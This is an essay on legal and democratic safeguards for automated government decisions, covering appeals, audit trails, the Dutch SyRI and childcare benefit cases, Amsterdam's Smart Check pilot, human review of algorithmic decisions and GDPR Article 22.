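In *Technological Due Process* (2008), Citron argued that automation had weakened the procedures that protect people from official mistakes. American agencies must give individuals notice and a hearing, and must usually give the public a say in general rules. Software makes rules and applies them to individuals at the same time, often without either safeguard. Much of the remedy she proposed concerns appeals.

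People need notice of a decision before they can appeal it. When Citron wrote, benefits systems in California and Texas had ended people's payments without prior notice. Other programs wrongly identified people as parents who owed child support, and some of those people learned of the supposed debt only when it was too late to dispute it.

The notice also has to give reasons that a person can answer. If it read "We counted a deposit of R3,000 on 4 March as income", the South African applicant would know to look for the funeral bill.

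An agency can give such reasons only if it has kept records. Citron wants every system to produce an audit trail showing the facts and rules behind each small step of a decision, and who entered the facts. The systems in Colorado and Texas produced no audit trail. An agency using a learned model would also need to save the version it used for each decision, since retraining can change the answer.

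An applicant who appeals needs enough time to collect her documents and enough money to live on until the appeal is decided. For Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people with low incomes, courts require a hearing before an agency cuts off someone's cover. That protects people who already receive a benefit, but not new applicants. An agency could make provisional payments to new applicants whose appeals take longer than a few weeks, although it would lose some of that money when appeals fail.

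The reviewer must have the legal power to change the software's decision and be allowed to consider new evidence, which South Africa's regulations ruled out. The reviewer must also be willing to disagree with the software. Citron worries that hearing officers trust computers too much, and that a claimant may lose unless she can reconstruct the entire correct calculation. Courts generally disqualify an officer only for a personal connection to the case, not for trusting the computer. Citron proposes training officers to expect errors and requiring them to explain in detail why they relied on the system's output.

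Finally, the agency should look for other people with the same problem. Discussions of appeals omit this requirement more often than any other, and software makes it fairly easy to meet. If the audit trail shows that a claim failed because the program counted a one-off deposit as income, the agency can search for every other claim that failed at that step. It can also add the case to the hypothetical claims that Citron wants agencies to run through their software before launch and after every change of policy. The next version would have to treat such a deposit correctly before it could go into use.

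### The cost of examining a program

An appellant may need an expert to show that the program itself is wrong. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), American courts decide how much procedure the government must provide by weighing the person's interest and the likely gain in accuracy against the government's interests, including cost. Citron argues that this test fails for software if a court weighs one case at a time.

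Suppose an expert would charge R500,000 to examine the South African program. An applicant who stands to lose R370 a month, or R4,440 a year, would have little reason to pay that alone, even if the expert were certain to find a fault. But if the same fault affects 10,000 applicants, they lose R44.4 million a year between them, and the examination is worth its cost if it has more than about a 1.1% chance of leading to a correction.

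In the older cases, better procedure made every decision more expensive. When nine pupils challenged their suspensions in *Goss v. Lopez*, the Supreme Court refused to require full hearings, partly because schools would have had to hold one for every future suspension. A programmer's correction to a line of code, by contrast, can be applied again at almost no extra expense.

Citron's argument is convincing, but it depends on the agency applying the correction to everyone, which the department behind Robodebt failed to do when it lost appeals. A machine-learning model may also have no faulty line of code to correct, and retraining it can create new errors. The argument is therefore strongest where the law requires an agency that loses an appeal to check similar cases and to test the repaired system before using it again.

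### What a court can review

Judges can review an automated system without becoming data scientists. In English administrative law, as Cobbe and colleagues describe it, a court generally asks whether officials reached a decision properly and leaves the merits to them. Officials must consider all relevant factors and ignore irrelevant ones, and they can take advice but can't hand the whole decision to someone else. English law imposes no general duty to give reasons, so courts have long reviewed decisions without a full account of the official's reasoning.

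The same approach works for a learned model. A court can ask which facts the designers chose, what data they trained the model on, what the agency entered about the claimant and how officials used the output. Most of these questions can be answered without explaining the model's inner workings, but the court does need records. Cobbe and colleagues call for records from four stages: commissioning the system, building the model, making decisions with it, and investigating it afterwards. The records must show what happened in practice, because staff often depart from the manual. For example, the manual may require an official to check every refusal, while the log shows that officials spent four seconds on each.

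Agencies sometimes lack these records because nobody thought to keep them. Cobbe and colleagues recommend deciding in advance who will need to hold whom to account, and recording what that person could use, though they admit that records achieve little unless somebody has the power to act on them. Saving everything instead would threaten claimants' privacy and leave courts with millions of files in which they could find little.

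The Dutch court that ruled against secretive welfare fraud detection in 2020 did have that power. The system, SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), combined government data on people's work, taxes, property, housing, benefits and fines to look for fraud. It gave people points for signs of possible abuse, and those who scored above a cut-off could be flagged in a "risk report" as worth investigating. Analysts checked for false positives before a report went out. Parliament had given the system a statutory basis from 2014.

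Five civil society organisations and two individuals sued the state, and the country's largest trade union federation joined them. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) accepted that fraud was serious enough to justify a system of this kind. But the judges held that the legislation did not protect private life well enough, because it did not disclose which facts raised a person's score or how the model worked, and required no independent review before a project began. The state said that the model was a simple decision tree, but the court could not verify this. The analysts' checks were not a sufficient safeguard, because their method for making the final selection was also secret.

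Appeals could hardly have exposed these faults. The authorities did not notify people about risk reports, although people could find out by asking. A person whose score stayed below the cut-off had nothing to appeal, even though the government had searched her records.

The ruling removed the legislation's binding effect, which no individual appeal could have done. But the court rejected SyRI only "in its current form". Its reasoning suggests that a new law with published indicators and independent review might survive. Parliament should decide whether such a law is desirable.

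### Whether some procedural rights are out of date

*Process Rights and the Automation of Public Services through AI*, an essay on the law and policy site Just Security, argues that three of the rules designed for human officials may need refining or limiting once machines allocate benefits better than people do.

One rule is that decisions must be reasonable by human standards. A program can find a good answer on very strange grounds. When AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in a 2016 match, it played a move that observers thought very unhuman. Another rule is that only an authorised official may decide, so a court can annul a decision if the official simply deferred to the machine. The essay argues that deferring may be right if the machine is much better than the official. The last rule is that officials must consider each case on its merits and not bind themselves in advance. Without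 this rule, a system might treat different cases alike, though human judgement has the opposite fault of treating similar cases differently.

Instead of these rules, the essay proposes that public law focus on how agencies buy and test their systems. Agencies would need documents showing where a system came from and how well it works. They would also have to disclose commercial interests and assess the likely effects on people.

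The essay is right that two applicants with identical bank accounts shouldn't get different answers because one met a generous caseworker. Its comparison with Go is much weaker. People could tell AlphaGo's move was good because the game had a winner whom both sides recognised, but no comparable result shows whether a grant was rightly refused. The proposed procurement checks measure how a system performs across many cases, so a system could pass them all and still be wrong about the funeral applicant, whose complaint is that her case is unusual.

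The essay states that its argument depends on technology reaching a point where human intervention makes the service worse, and it presents its optimism about what will replace the old rights as conjecture. The right to be heard is not among the three rights it would limit. A government could therefore let a program apply one rule uniformly at first and offer a full appeal to anyone who says the rule overlooks something. That would keep most of the consistency while still letting the applicant produce her funeral bill.

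### Means of democratic oversight

Democratic oversight, which covers the whole system, came very late in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, an algorithm played a leading role in falsely accusing tens of thousands of families of fraud, and the government resigned. Families fell into debt and some lost their homes. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) describes a system that learned from experience without meaningful human oversight and flagged people without Dutch nationality more often.

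Such a system can make uneven checking more uneven. Suppose 5% of claims in each of two groups contain an irregularity, and officials check 200 claims from the first group and 40 from the second. They will find about ten irregularities in the first group and two in the second. If the groups are the same size, a model that treats unchecked claims as correct will then rate the first group as five times as risky and send even more of its members for checks. A family that wins its appeal clears its own name, but the appeal does not reveal that uneven checking produced the difference in risk ratings.

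Forcing a government to resign is about the heaviest sanction a parliament can impose, but it doesn't return homes to the people who lost them. Several other checks can work earlier.

| Means | Who can set it in motion | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Public register | The deployer, under a duty to publish | Nothing directly, but it gives critics and litigants facts to use |
| Legislative approval | A government that wants to start or substantially alter a system | Whether the system may operate, and within what limits |
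| Reporting duty | The deployer, on fixed dates | Nothing directly, but legislators can respond with new rules or a smaller budget |
| Expiry date | Nobody needs to act | The system ends unless the legislature renews it |
| Participation by affected groups | Usually the deployer, unless the law gives the groups a right to intervene | The design, and the final decision only if their view is binding |
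| Power to switch off | A minister, a court or an independent body, depending on the law | Whether the system keeps running, and for which cases |

Public registers of automated systems are the easiest form of oversight to introduce, and Chile, Connecticut, Helsinki and Amsterdam have each required or set up one. People can't ask for documents about a system they have never heard of, so even a short entry helps. But Bogiatzis-Gibbons found that the Helsinki and Amsterdam registers lacked basic figures on accuracy or fairness for many systems. Few citizens will read registers, so they are useful mainly where journalists and campaigning organisations have time to study them.

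Bogiatzis-Gibbons wants a specific law to authorise predictive technology in government systems that significantly affect people, because agencies otherwise treat adopting it as a routine software purchase. Legislators can then require reports to check whether the system works as they expected. An annual report would have shown South Africa's parliament how often grant appeals failed, without anyone having to sue.

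If the law authorises an automated system only for a fixed term, its supporters must assemble a majority to keep it, whereas normally its opponents must assemble one to end it. Members may renew the system without much thought, and a deadlocked parliament could let a useful one lapse by accident. The law should therefore make only the automated method expire and leave in place the benefit that the system administers.

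The power to switch off a system is a weak safeguard if only the minister who introduced the system holds it. Bogiatzis-Gibbons borrows an idea from the Chinese revolutionary leader Sun Yat-sen, who proposed a separate branch of government to audit and censure the others. Taiwan partly adopted his proposal. Elsewhere, the legislature could give an independent agency the power to stop or restrict a system, appoint the agency's board, and allow board members to be removed only for good cause.

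When an automated system is shut off, someone also has to be able to do its work. After Kentucky withdrew an error-prone program for detecting welfare fraud, its social workers still lacked the skills they had lost. If a court stopped SASSA's program, millions of people would be waiting for decisions that the agency couldn't make by hand. A shut-off power therefore needs a plan for the interim, such as continuing to pay existing recipients while the agency repairs the fault, or judges and regulators will be reluctant to use it.

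### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a welfare system that would avoid the earlier scandals. Smart Check was a learned model that used 15 pieces of data to flag social assistance applications for investigation. According to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, one employee then checked whether each flag was justified, another investigated, and a third from a different department made the final decision.

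Amsterdam took bias more seriously than many others. It tested its welfare fraud model, found bias and revised the model. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, Rotterdam had never run code to test whether its welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

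At the end of 2021 the developers also presented the model to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 citizens and representatives of interest groups that advised the city on work and welfare. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research site, records that in March 2022 the council advised stopping the project. It objected that treating age as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, and that searching so much personal data for a small number of irregularities was disproportionate. It also complained that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. The developers removed variables that might discriminate but continued the project.

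The city piloted the Smart Check model on real applications between April and August 2023. In the city's evaluation, the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but the city could not determine whether it discriminated. Journalists who investigated the project concluded that some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women, according to a summary published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

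In November 2023 Hans de Zwart, a researcher whom the developers had asked for advice, recommended ending the project. He thought that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it was useful enough to justify that risk. The alderman responsible, Groot Wassink, stopped development that month because he could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. Two parties on the city council asked for a technical briefing on the model and the evaluation, and in April 2024 the council agreed with the decision to stop.

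Abandoning Smart Check may not have made welfare checks fairer. It left the city with the old method, in which employees choose whom to investigate, and they may discriminate too. According to the register entry, the model treated groups more equally than the existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, though that analysis seems to predate the pilot. If the analysis was right, the city may have rejected the less biased method because its bias was easier to measure. Still, elected representatives were entitled to decide not to experiment on people applying for social assistance without better evidence.

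The case also shows the limits of registers. The Smart Check entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the system as out of use and describes the advantages the city expected from it, but doesn't include the city's reasons for giving it up.

### Expertise and participation for show

The Participation Council is some evidence against one objection to democratic oversight, that ordinary people and politicians don't understand the technology. Its members did not build models, but they identified a questionable variable and asked whether the whole exercise was proportionate. More than a year later, de Zwart and the alderman were not certain about the same issue of discrimination.

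Bogiatzis-Gibbons answers the objection by dividing the work. Citizens can decide what values a system should serve, examine what experts say about its effects and set binding rules without having to choose accuracy metrics or training data. This is sensible, but some technical choices are also choices about values, because a fairness metric can determine which group bears more of the errors. Citizens would need someone to explain such choices, and that person may influence the result. In Amsterdam the developers themselves presented the model to the Participation Council. An oversight body should therefore have money to hire its own adviser and the right to question competing experts.

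The other objection is that agencies consult people for show. Amsterdam's case partly supports this, since the city received a clear recommendation to stop in March 2022 and began using the model 13 months later. The consultation did change the design, but an alderman and elected councillors made the decision to stop. The Participation Council ceased to exist in 2024.

Bogiatzis-Gibbons would make participation binding, because consultation without power can become a cynical way of disposing of complaints. A veto would go too far for a body like Amsterdam's, because it would let fifteen people whom the city's voters did not elect overrule elected representatives. It would be better to let the body force a public vote. If it advised against a system, the city could not start a pilot until elected councillors had debated the objections and voted to go ahead. Amsterdam's councillors would then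 have had to vote on Smart Check before the city used it on any applicants.

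## What a human in the decision is for, and whether review delivers it

Amsterdam's Smart Check could not refuse anybody by itself, because city employees made every final decision. Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that policymakers in the United States now treat a human in the loop as the default safeguard for AI in government. That human protects people only if she has a definite job and can do it. Her job might be to catch the software's mistakes, make exceptions, answer for the result, treat the person affected as an equal, or refuse an unlawful order.

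In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the legal scholar Huq (2020) concludes that people have no right to a human decision from the state. He points out that people design and install every system, so every system would already satisfy a right to "some" human involvement. For the right to mean anything, a person must judge the case after the software has classified the subject. That person could be a caseworker who must approve a refusal before it takes effect or an officer who reconsiders it later.

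### Catching mistakes

The data scientist Cathy O'Neil describes how Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. Most people who want a human in the loop probably have a case like this in mind.

Huq thinks the story is misleading because it leaves out the mistakes that reviewers introduce. In two studies he cites, probation officers who overrode a statistical tool's assessments of offenders made the predictions less accurate overall. He also points to American federal judges, who until 2005 had to follow sentencing guidelines that worked like a very simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, sentences depended much more on which judge a defendant got, and in some places the differences between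 judges almost doubled. Some studies found that racial disparities grew too.

Whether review helps depends on how often the reviewer corrects a wrong decision and how often she spoils a right one. If *e* is the program's error rate, *c* the share of wrong decisions she corrects and *w* the share of right decisions she overturns, then:

error rate after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Suppose a program decides 10,000 claims and gets 5% wrong. One reviewer rereads the same file the program used, and another also telephones the claimant. With invented but not unreasonable rates for each, the results are:

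| Review | Wrong decisions corrected | Right decisions overturned | Mistakes remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Rereading the file (*c* = 40%, *w* = 3%) | 200 | 285 | 585 |
| Telephoning as well (*c* = 60%, *w* = 1%) | 300 | 95 | 295 |

The first reviewer overturns only 3% of the right decisions, but she still makes things worse because right decisions far outnumber wrong ones. The more accurate the program, the smaller the share of right decisions she can overturn before she does net harm. If the program got only 1% of claims wrong, a reviewer who corrected 40% of those errors would do net harm once she overturned more than about 0.4% of the right decisions.

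Huq's evidence is strongest against reviewers who second-guess a prediction. The probation officers were estimating what offenders would do, which nobody could look up. Taylor's problem was a false record, which a reviewer can check against other evidence. The sentencing example is even weaker as evidence about accuracy, because judges who disagree more do not necessarily make more mistakes. Huq himself notes that calling a disparity unwarranted requires some idea of why we punish.

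He also considers a more modest right to human review of unfavourable decisions only, perhaps only those close to the threshold. He objects that people with false stories would also ask for review, that wealth and education would probably influence who asked, and that the reviewer would have no easy way to tell which stories were true. Wrongly reversing a refusal can also harm other people. A judge who releases the wrong defendant may enable a violent crime, and a grant paid to someone who doesn't qualify could have gone to a needier person.

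Those drawbacks are real, but counting mistakes can't show whether review is worth having despite them. Suppose reviewers examine 2,000 refusals, of which 300 are wrong. They reverse 150 of the wrong refusals and 170 of the right ones. This adds 20 mistakes overall, but 150 more people who qualify for the grant receive it, along with 170 who don't qualify. Anyone who thinks that going hungry is much worse than receiving an undeserved R370 will call this an improvement. Parliament should decide how to weigh the two kinds of mistake, as it should decide how many honest people a fraud model may flag.

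Huq's best point is that an agency that pays people to reread files may have less money left to test and repair the program, and that correcting cases one at a time can keep a poor system in use. He allows that individual review may help to reveal system-wide faults. But if that were the only aim, the agency could have people examine a random sample and let the program decide the rest. The argument for having a person in every case therefore has to rest on what that person does for the individual claimant, who gets nothing from a repair made six months later.

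### Making exceptions

A caseworker could have made an exception for the South African applicant's funeral money. Huq doubts there is much room for such exceptions. When the law sets a speed limit of 50 miles an hour, it deliberately excludes anything else the driver might say. If the law lists everything that counts, a person who listens to other facts can only waste time or break the law. A law that told people to "drive reasonably" would let the driver explain herself, but officials who apply such a standard thousands of times tend to develop fixed sub-rules, so new facts rarely matter there either.

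This works for speed limits but less well for the grant, because the parties disagreed about what the rule was. If "income" never included other people's money for a burial, the applicant didn't need an exception from SASSA. Agencies often can't tell a closed rule from an open one until an unusual case turns up. Huq also accepts that learned models are unsuitable for decisions with an ethical or other normative element, and deciding whose money should count as income is arguably such a decision.

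Discretion can make treatment less consistent. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, describes a dilemma that judges, teachers and social workers have always faced. They have to treat everyone alike by following rules and also respond to each person's circumstances, and doing more of one means doing less of the other. Software shifts the balance towards rules. A caseworker who hears about a funeral can make an exception, but the next caseworker may be less sympathetic.

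Some of this inconsistency is avoidable. An agency needs a person to recognise the first funeral collection, but once it has changed its form to cover such collections, it hardly needs a person for later ones. It still needs someone to recognise the next unforeseen circumstance, and nobody knows in advance which claim will involve one.

### Answering for the result

An official who signs a refusal can be asked why she did it. Her manager can discipline her, and a court can find that she ignored something relevant. She can also feel ashamed of the decision or lose her job over it, neither of which is possible for a program.

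Courts and parliaments can question not only the person who signed a decision but also whoever chose the rule, the data and the threshold, and those choices usually had far more influence over the result. So a decision doesn't necessarily need a signature. A signature adds something only if the person who signed could have decided otherwise.

Human review may do harm when the reviewer has no real power over the decision. Clyde (2021), in *Human-in-the-Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability*, gives the example of social network moderators. Software selects suspicious posts and removes some immediately. A moderator sees only the rest, under pressure to work fast, and has to tick boxes that match the company's policies. Clyde argues that such reviewers take on responsibility for decisions without getting any power over them, while the executives and engineers who designed the process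 keep that power. Green makes the same complaint about government, where he thinks requirements for human oversight let agencies and vendors push accountability for an algorithm's harms down to junior staff.

Suppose a program with a badly chosen threshold stops 1,000 payments that should have continued. The agency has one fault to explain if the program acted alone. But if caseworkers approved each stoppage in a few minutes, the agency can blame them for 1,000 separate failures to check carefully. It may even discipline some of them and keep the threshold.

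The prospect of blame also affects what a caseworker does. If she follows the program and it is wrong, she can say that she relied on the approved tool, but if she wrongly overrides it, the mistake is hers alone. A cautious caseworker will therefore agree with the program even when she has doubts. Making individuals answerable can thus discourage the disagreement that review depends on, even though it is supposed to improve review.

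### Being judged by an equal

A juror who convicts someone today could be a defendant tomorrow, judged by other citizens. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, call this role-reversibility. They argue that people who judge others should be liable to judgement themselves, because each then thinks "there but for the grace of God", and because judging one another becomes part of how citizens govern themselves. They think this is among the best reasons for keeping jury trials, although it is not why jury trials arose. Software doesn't meet this condition because it is never put on trial. They suggest, not entirely seriously, that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

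Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility matters as a means to other ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. For example, if judges' own liability to judgement mainly restrains their cruelty and favouritism, a program with neither fault would not need the restraint. Role-reversibility could then be necessary for human judges but not for AI judges.

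Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can answer that their reason never depended on results. In a later article, they describe it as a reason to keep some judgements human even if machines became better by every measure of usefulness. No trial of AI judges could therefore settle the disagreement, but readers who want to know what is lost when the results are the same may find this answer rather weak.

Roles are also often reversible only in theory. A well-paid official who decides on R370 grants doesn't expect to need one. But a member of parliament who votes for speed cameras can be caught by one, so the people who made the rule live under it even though no human judges the speeding. Role-reversibility therefore seems to support human judgement most strongly in criminal trials, where the law binds everybody and a jury can represent everybody. It gives a claimant much less reason to prefer a caseworker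 to a program.

Huq goes further and questions whether a human decision-maker shows more respect than software does. In a busy welfare office, a powerful stranger may judge a claimant in two minutes, discuss her failings in front of others and take a dislike to her. She might feel less humiliated by a program that doesn't judge her character. This is surely true of some offices and some claimants. It doesn't make software respectful, but it means an agency can't show respect just by involving a person.

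A person can offer mercy, and software perhaps can't. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system depends on it, and that nobody could automate it even in principle. Huq answers that mercy is a poor foundation for a right, since no one is entitled to it, and that even criminal courts now show very little. The first objection is too quick, because a defendant who has no right to a lenient sentence may still have a right to a hearing before someone capable of giving one. But judges show mercy to some people and not others, and if they save it for defendants who remind them of themselves, it will reinforce privilege more than it advances equality.

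In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) criticise the common argument that human decisions are so flawed that machines must be an improvement. They say that deciding about people involves special emotional and moral considerations. That seems right for sentencing or taking a child into care, but it is harder to see what emotions should contribute to deciding whether R400 is less than R624.

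### Refusing an unlawful order

A government that wanted to stop paying grants in districts that voted against it would need officials to draw up the list, stop the payments and turn away the people who complained. Any of them might refuse, stall or telephone a journalist. Davidson and co-authors argued in 2025 that replacing officials with obedient AI systems removes this check on people who try to seize power, because far fewer people would have to cooperate.

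If each person who receives an unlawful order has a 10% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 0.5% (0.9⁵⁰) when the order goes to 50 caseworkers, and 73% (0.9³) when it goes to three engineers who can change the program. This assumes that people decide independently. The caseworkers may all fear the same minister, which would raise the 0.5% figure, but 50 caseworkers are still likely to be a stronger safeguard than three engineers.

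There is reason to doubt that officials will refuse unlawful orders, because historically they have often obeyed. Robodebt ran for more than four years even though legal advice against it was on file. Refusal can also obstruct a legitimate government. A registrar who won't marry couples whom parliament has allowed to marry is exercising the same independence as one who won't falsify the electoral roll, and voters chose neither of them. The power to refuse could instead go to courts, though they act slowly, or software could be built to reject orders without a legal basis, though whoever controls it may be able to remove that restriction.

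Huq's critique does not really apply to this function. He is looking for an individual right, whereas the protection against unlawful orders belongs to everybody, including people who would rather have a program decide their own claim. He accepts that relying exclusively on machines makes a state power easier to use, so requiring a human role can slow its use. His example is armed drones, where keeping a person involved might prevent a rapid increase in killing. He also thinks a liberal constitutional democracy has some reason to keep a place where officials can revise or second-guess what those in authority want, though not necessarily in each decision.

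A caseworker who sees only a name and a score can't tell that the government has targeted her district, so she has no reason to refuse to act on the score. The people who carry out decisions are a check on abuse only if they can see enough of the pattern to recognise it, and if enough of them are left.

### What reviewers manage in practice

Green examined 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. By oversight he means a human in the loop. Twenty-three of the documents were laws or bills, eight were guidance, and ten concerned two controversial kinds of American risk assessment, those used in criminal justice and a tool for screening families in Allegheny County.

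He found that the documents rarely cite evidence that such oversight protects anyone. Those that do discuss evidence tend to express doubts, mostly about people relying too much on the algorithm's advice. Because his survey of policies couldn't show how well reviewers perform, he also draws on experiments and other research. He concludes that most of it suggests people can't reliably do what the policies require. He adds that the policies make matters worse by giving agencies a false sense of security about tools they should not have adopted.

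Green and Huq are both pessimistic about human reviewers but worry about different failures. Huq's evidence is mostly about people who overrode a tool when they should have followed it, and in 2020 he saw no strong evidence yet that people defer too much to machine learning. Two years later, Green emphasised reviewers who fail to correct an algorithm's mistakes. Both failures can occur in the same office. A caseworker may accept nearly all of a tool's recommendations on a busy afternoon and use her few overrides on claimants she likes or distrusts. Her average override rate would look normal, so an agency that monitored only that rate would miss both failures.

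They also draw different lessons. Huq proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" wherever machines are suitable, protected by testing and auditing. Green would first ask whether the agency should use the algorithm at all. Before adopting one for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing and give evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and the public would then have to review and approve the justification. He thinks an agency shouldn't use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or isn't trustworthy, however much oversight it has.

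Huq's evidence dates from 2020 or earlier and Green's from 2022 or earlier, so we can learn little from either about officials who work with current language models. A persuasive page of reasons from a model might make an official more likely to agree than a bare score would. The page might also make a mistake easier to spot, if it includes a claim the official knows is false.

### What a reviewer needs

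Nevada's plan for unemployment appeals shows how poor the conditions for human review can be. A tool would read hearing transcripts and documents and recommend approving, denying or modifying the claim, and a human referee would review the recommendation. AUSPUBLAW reports that the aim was to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. The referee would sign the document if she agreed, but otherwise she would have to revise it, and the department would investigate the discrepancy.

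Five minutes is hardly enough to read a hearing transcript, so the referee would have to rely largely on the tool's analysis of it. If one case made her suspicious and she gave it the old three hours, she would use up the time allotted to 36 rulings. Investigating the cases in which she disagrees with the tool could reveal a fault in it. But if she knows that the department investigates only those cases, she has a reason to avoid disagreeing. The department could reduce that pressure by also investigating a random sample of the cases in which she agrees.

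Wagner, Kuebler and Zalnieriute (2025), in *Humans in the loop*, list much of what to ask about any such arrangement: what options the person has, what data she sees, whether she has enough time, and what accountability and liability come with her decision. The answers depend on one another. More time is useless to a caseworker who sees only the score, and full access to the file is useless if she needs her manager's permission to disagree. (Courts and regulators have their own tests of whether a person's involvement is meaningful.)

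For the South African grant, a reviewer would need to see the bank entries, not just their total, and be able to phone the applicant. It might help if she formed a view before seeing the program's recommendation. She would need the power to pay the claim or postpone a refusal while someone looks for a document. Her manager shouldn't judge her by how many files she closes, or penalize her for overriding the program unless she turns out to be wrong.

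Clyde thinks that this is self-defeating, because an agency with enough staff to review every decision so carefully that they could defend it as their own would have no need for the software. That overstates the problem, because software can still collect the records and settle the easy approvals. But if reviewers spent ten minutes a year on each of the 15 million people on SASSA's system, the work would take 2.5 million hours, or about 1,560 full-time staff working 1,600 hours each. That would be expensive but conceivable. If SASSA reassessed everyone monthly, it would need nearly 19,000 staff. Reviewing only refusals, the decisions that leave people without food, would take far fewer.

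An agency can test its reviewers by mixing claims the program is known to have decided wrongly, say 100 of them, into their ordinary work, along with a larger number it decided correctly, and counting how many of each the reviewers overturn. Those two figures are the *c* and *w* in the formula above. Without them, the agency doesn't know whether human review prevents mistakes or adds to them.

### Whether people accept decisions without a human

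Agencies also keep people involved in decisions because the public prefers it. Some research suggests that people see human judges as fairer than AI judges. Lat calls this difference the "human-AI fairness gap" in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)*.

Starke and Lünich, in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, tested how people react to different ways of setting the European Union's annual budget. In April 2019 they randomly assigned 572 volunteers from an online panel to one of three descriptions, in which politicians decided, an AI system decided, or the AI system suggested decisions that politicians then passed. Everyone saw the same budget.

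On a five-point scale of whether citizens had a say, respondents gave politicians acting alone an average of only 1.9. They rated the AI system about half a point lower than that, and politicians who passed the system's suggestions about a quarter of a point lower. When asked whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate, they rated the AI system about a third of a point below politicians alone, but their ratings of politicians with and without the system did not differ significantly. Their willingness to accept the decision followed the same pattern. They also thought the AI system was less likely to achieve the budget's goals, although it had produced an identical budget.

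The effects were small, and the volunteers did not represent any country's population. People may also want elected politicians to control a budget but not care who works out their tax refund. The more interesting result is how much a human role seems to have reassured respondents. The experiment compared brief descriptions, so it can't show how they would have felt if they had learned that the politicians approved every suggestion without reading it. If they would have been just as content, an agency could win public approval with the nominal review that Green warns about.

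A human role doesn't reassure people everywhere. *Power in the Loop* (2026) studied China's covid-era Health Code, which combined an algorithm's assessment of risk with officials' discretion. Respondents considered a quarantine decision made when they were confident they posed no risk. They were less likely to call the decision reasonable if officials had taken part than if the algorithm had decided alone. The difference remained after controlling for trust in local and central government. If fear distorted the answers, it presumably made people reluctant to criticise officials, in which case the true difference may be larger.

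Ethnic minorities, women and people registered as rural residents were especially likely to find the fully automated decision more legitimate. Communist Party members tended towards the opposite view. The study's explanation is that disadvantaged groups expect officials to discriminate against them, whereas party members can hope to benefit from an official's flexibility. That fits Huq's remark about hostile strangers in welfare offices. It is also doubtful that everyone prefers human judgement, since people's preferences seem to depend partly on how they expect the human to treat them.

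Preferences may also change. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public could one day call for AI to make government decisions, and Huq thinks what strikes us as dehumanising may seem ordinary to our children. If a human decision were rightful only because people currently prefer one, automation would become rightful as soon as they got used to it, and Stone and Mittelstadt warn that people stop questioning services they use every day.

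Public acceptance still matters for practical reasons. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a very effective model for finding defective water pipes because residents objected. People then chose where to look, and found defective pipes at a much lower rate. An accurate system that the public won't tolerate may help nobody, so a city that wants to use one has to find out what people object to and whether they are right.

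When members of a minority say in surveys that they would rather face an algorithm than an official, the government has good reason to investigate its officials. But surveys cannot settle questions of legitimacy, and this preference does not show that either the algorithm or the official has any right to confine them.

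## Where the law allows decisions without a human

In Europe, whether the law lets an authority or a company leave a decision to software mostly depends on whether the decision is based "solely" on automated processing. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from relying on a computer alone to judge someone's behaviour. An EU directive extended the restriction to other decisions in 1995, and since 2018 it has been in Article 22 of the GDPR.

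### Decisions based "solely" on automated processing

Article 22 applies to a decision that software makes alone and that has legal or similarly significant effects. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect, and refusing an online loan application counts as similarly significant. The article allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person get a human to intervene, state her view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards. The conditions are stricter for sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

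Although Article 22 is worded as a right, European regulators have read it as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody complains. That reading protects many more people, since nearly two in five residents surveyed by the Dutch data protection authority did not know they had a right to human intervention (PPC Land, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026).

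Because Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, it can protect one person but not another whose case looks the same. Suppose a bank's software refuses a borrower because of her credit score, while a clerk at another bank reads the same score, glances at the file and refuses her neighbour. The borrower can rely on Article 22. Her neighbour may also be able to, depending largely on what the clerk did. If any human presence were enough to avoid the rule, every bank could do so by hiring someone to approve the software's decisions without reviewing them.

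Regulators have tried to prevent this by requiring the human involvement to be meaningful. Under their 2017 guidelines, "a token review" doesn't count, and the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In draft guidance from 2025, the Dutch authority added that reviewers must use their power to overrule the software when a case warrants it. This addition is sensible but hard to enforce, because override rates alone don't show whether reviewers overrule the software when they should.

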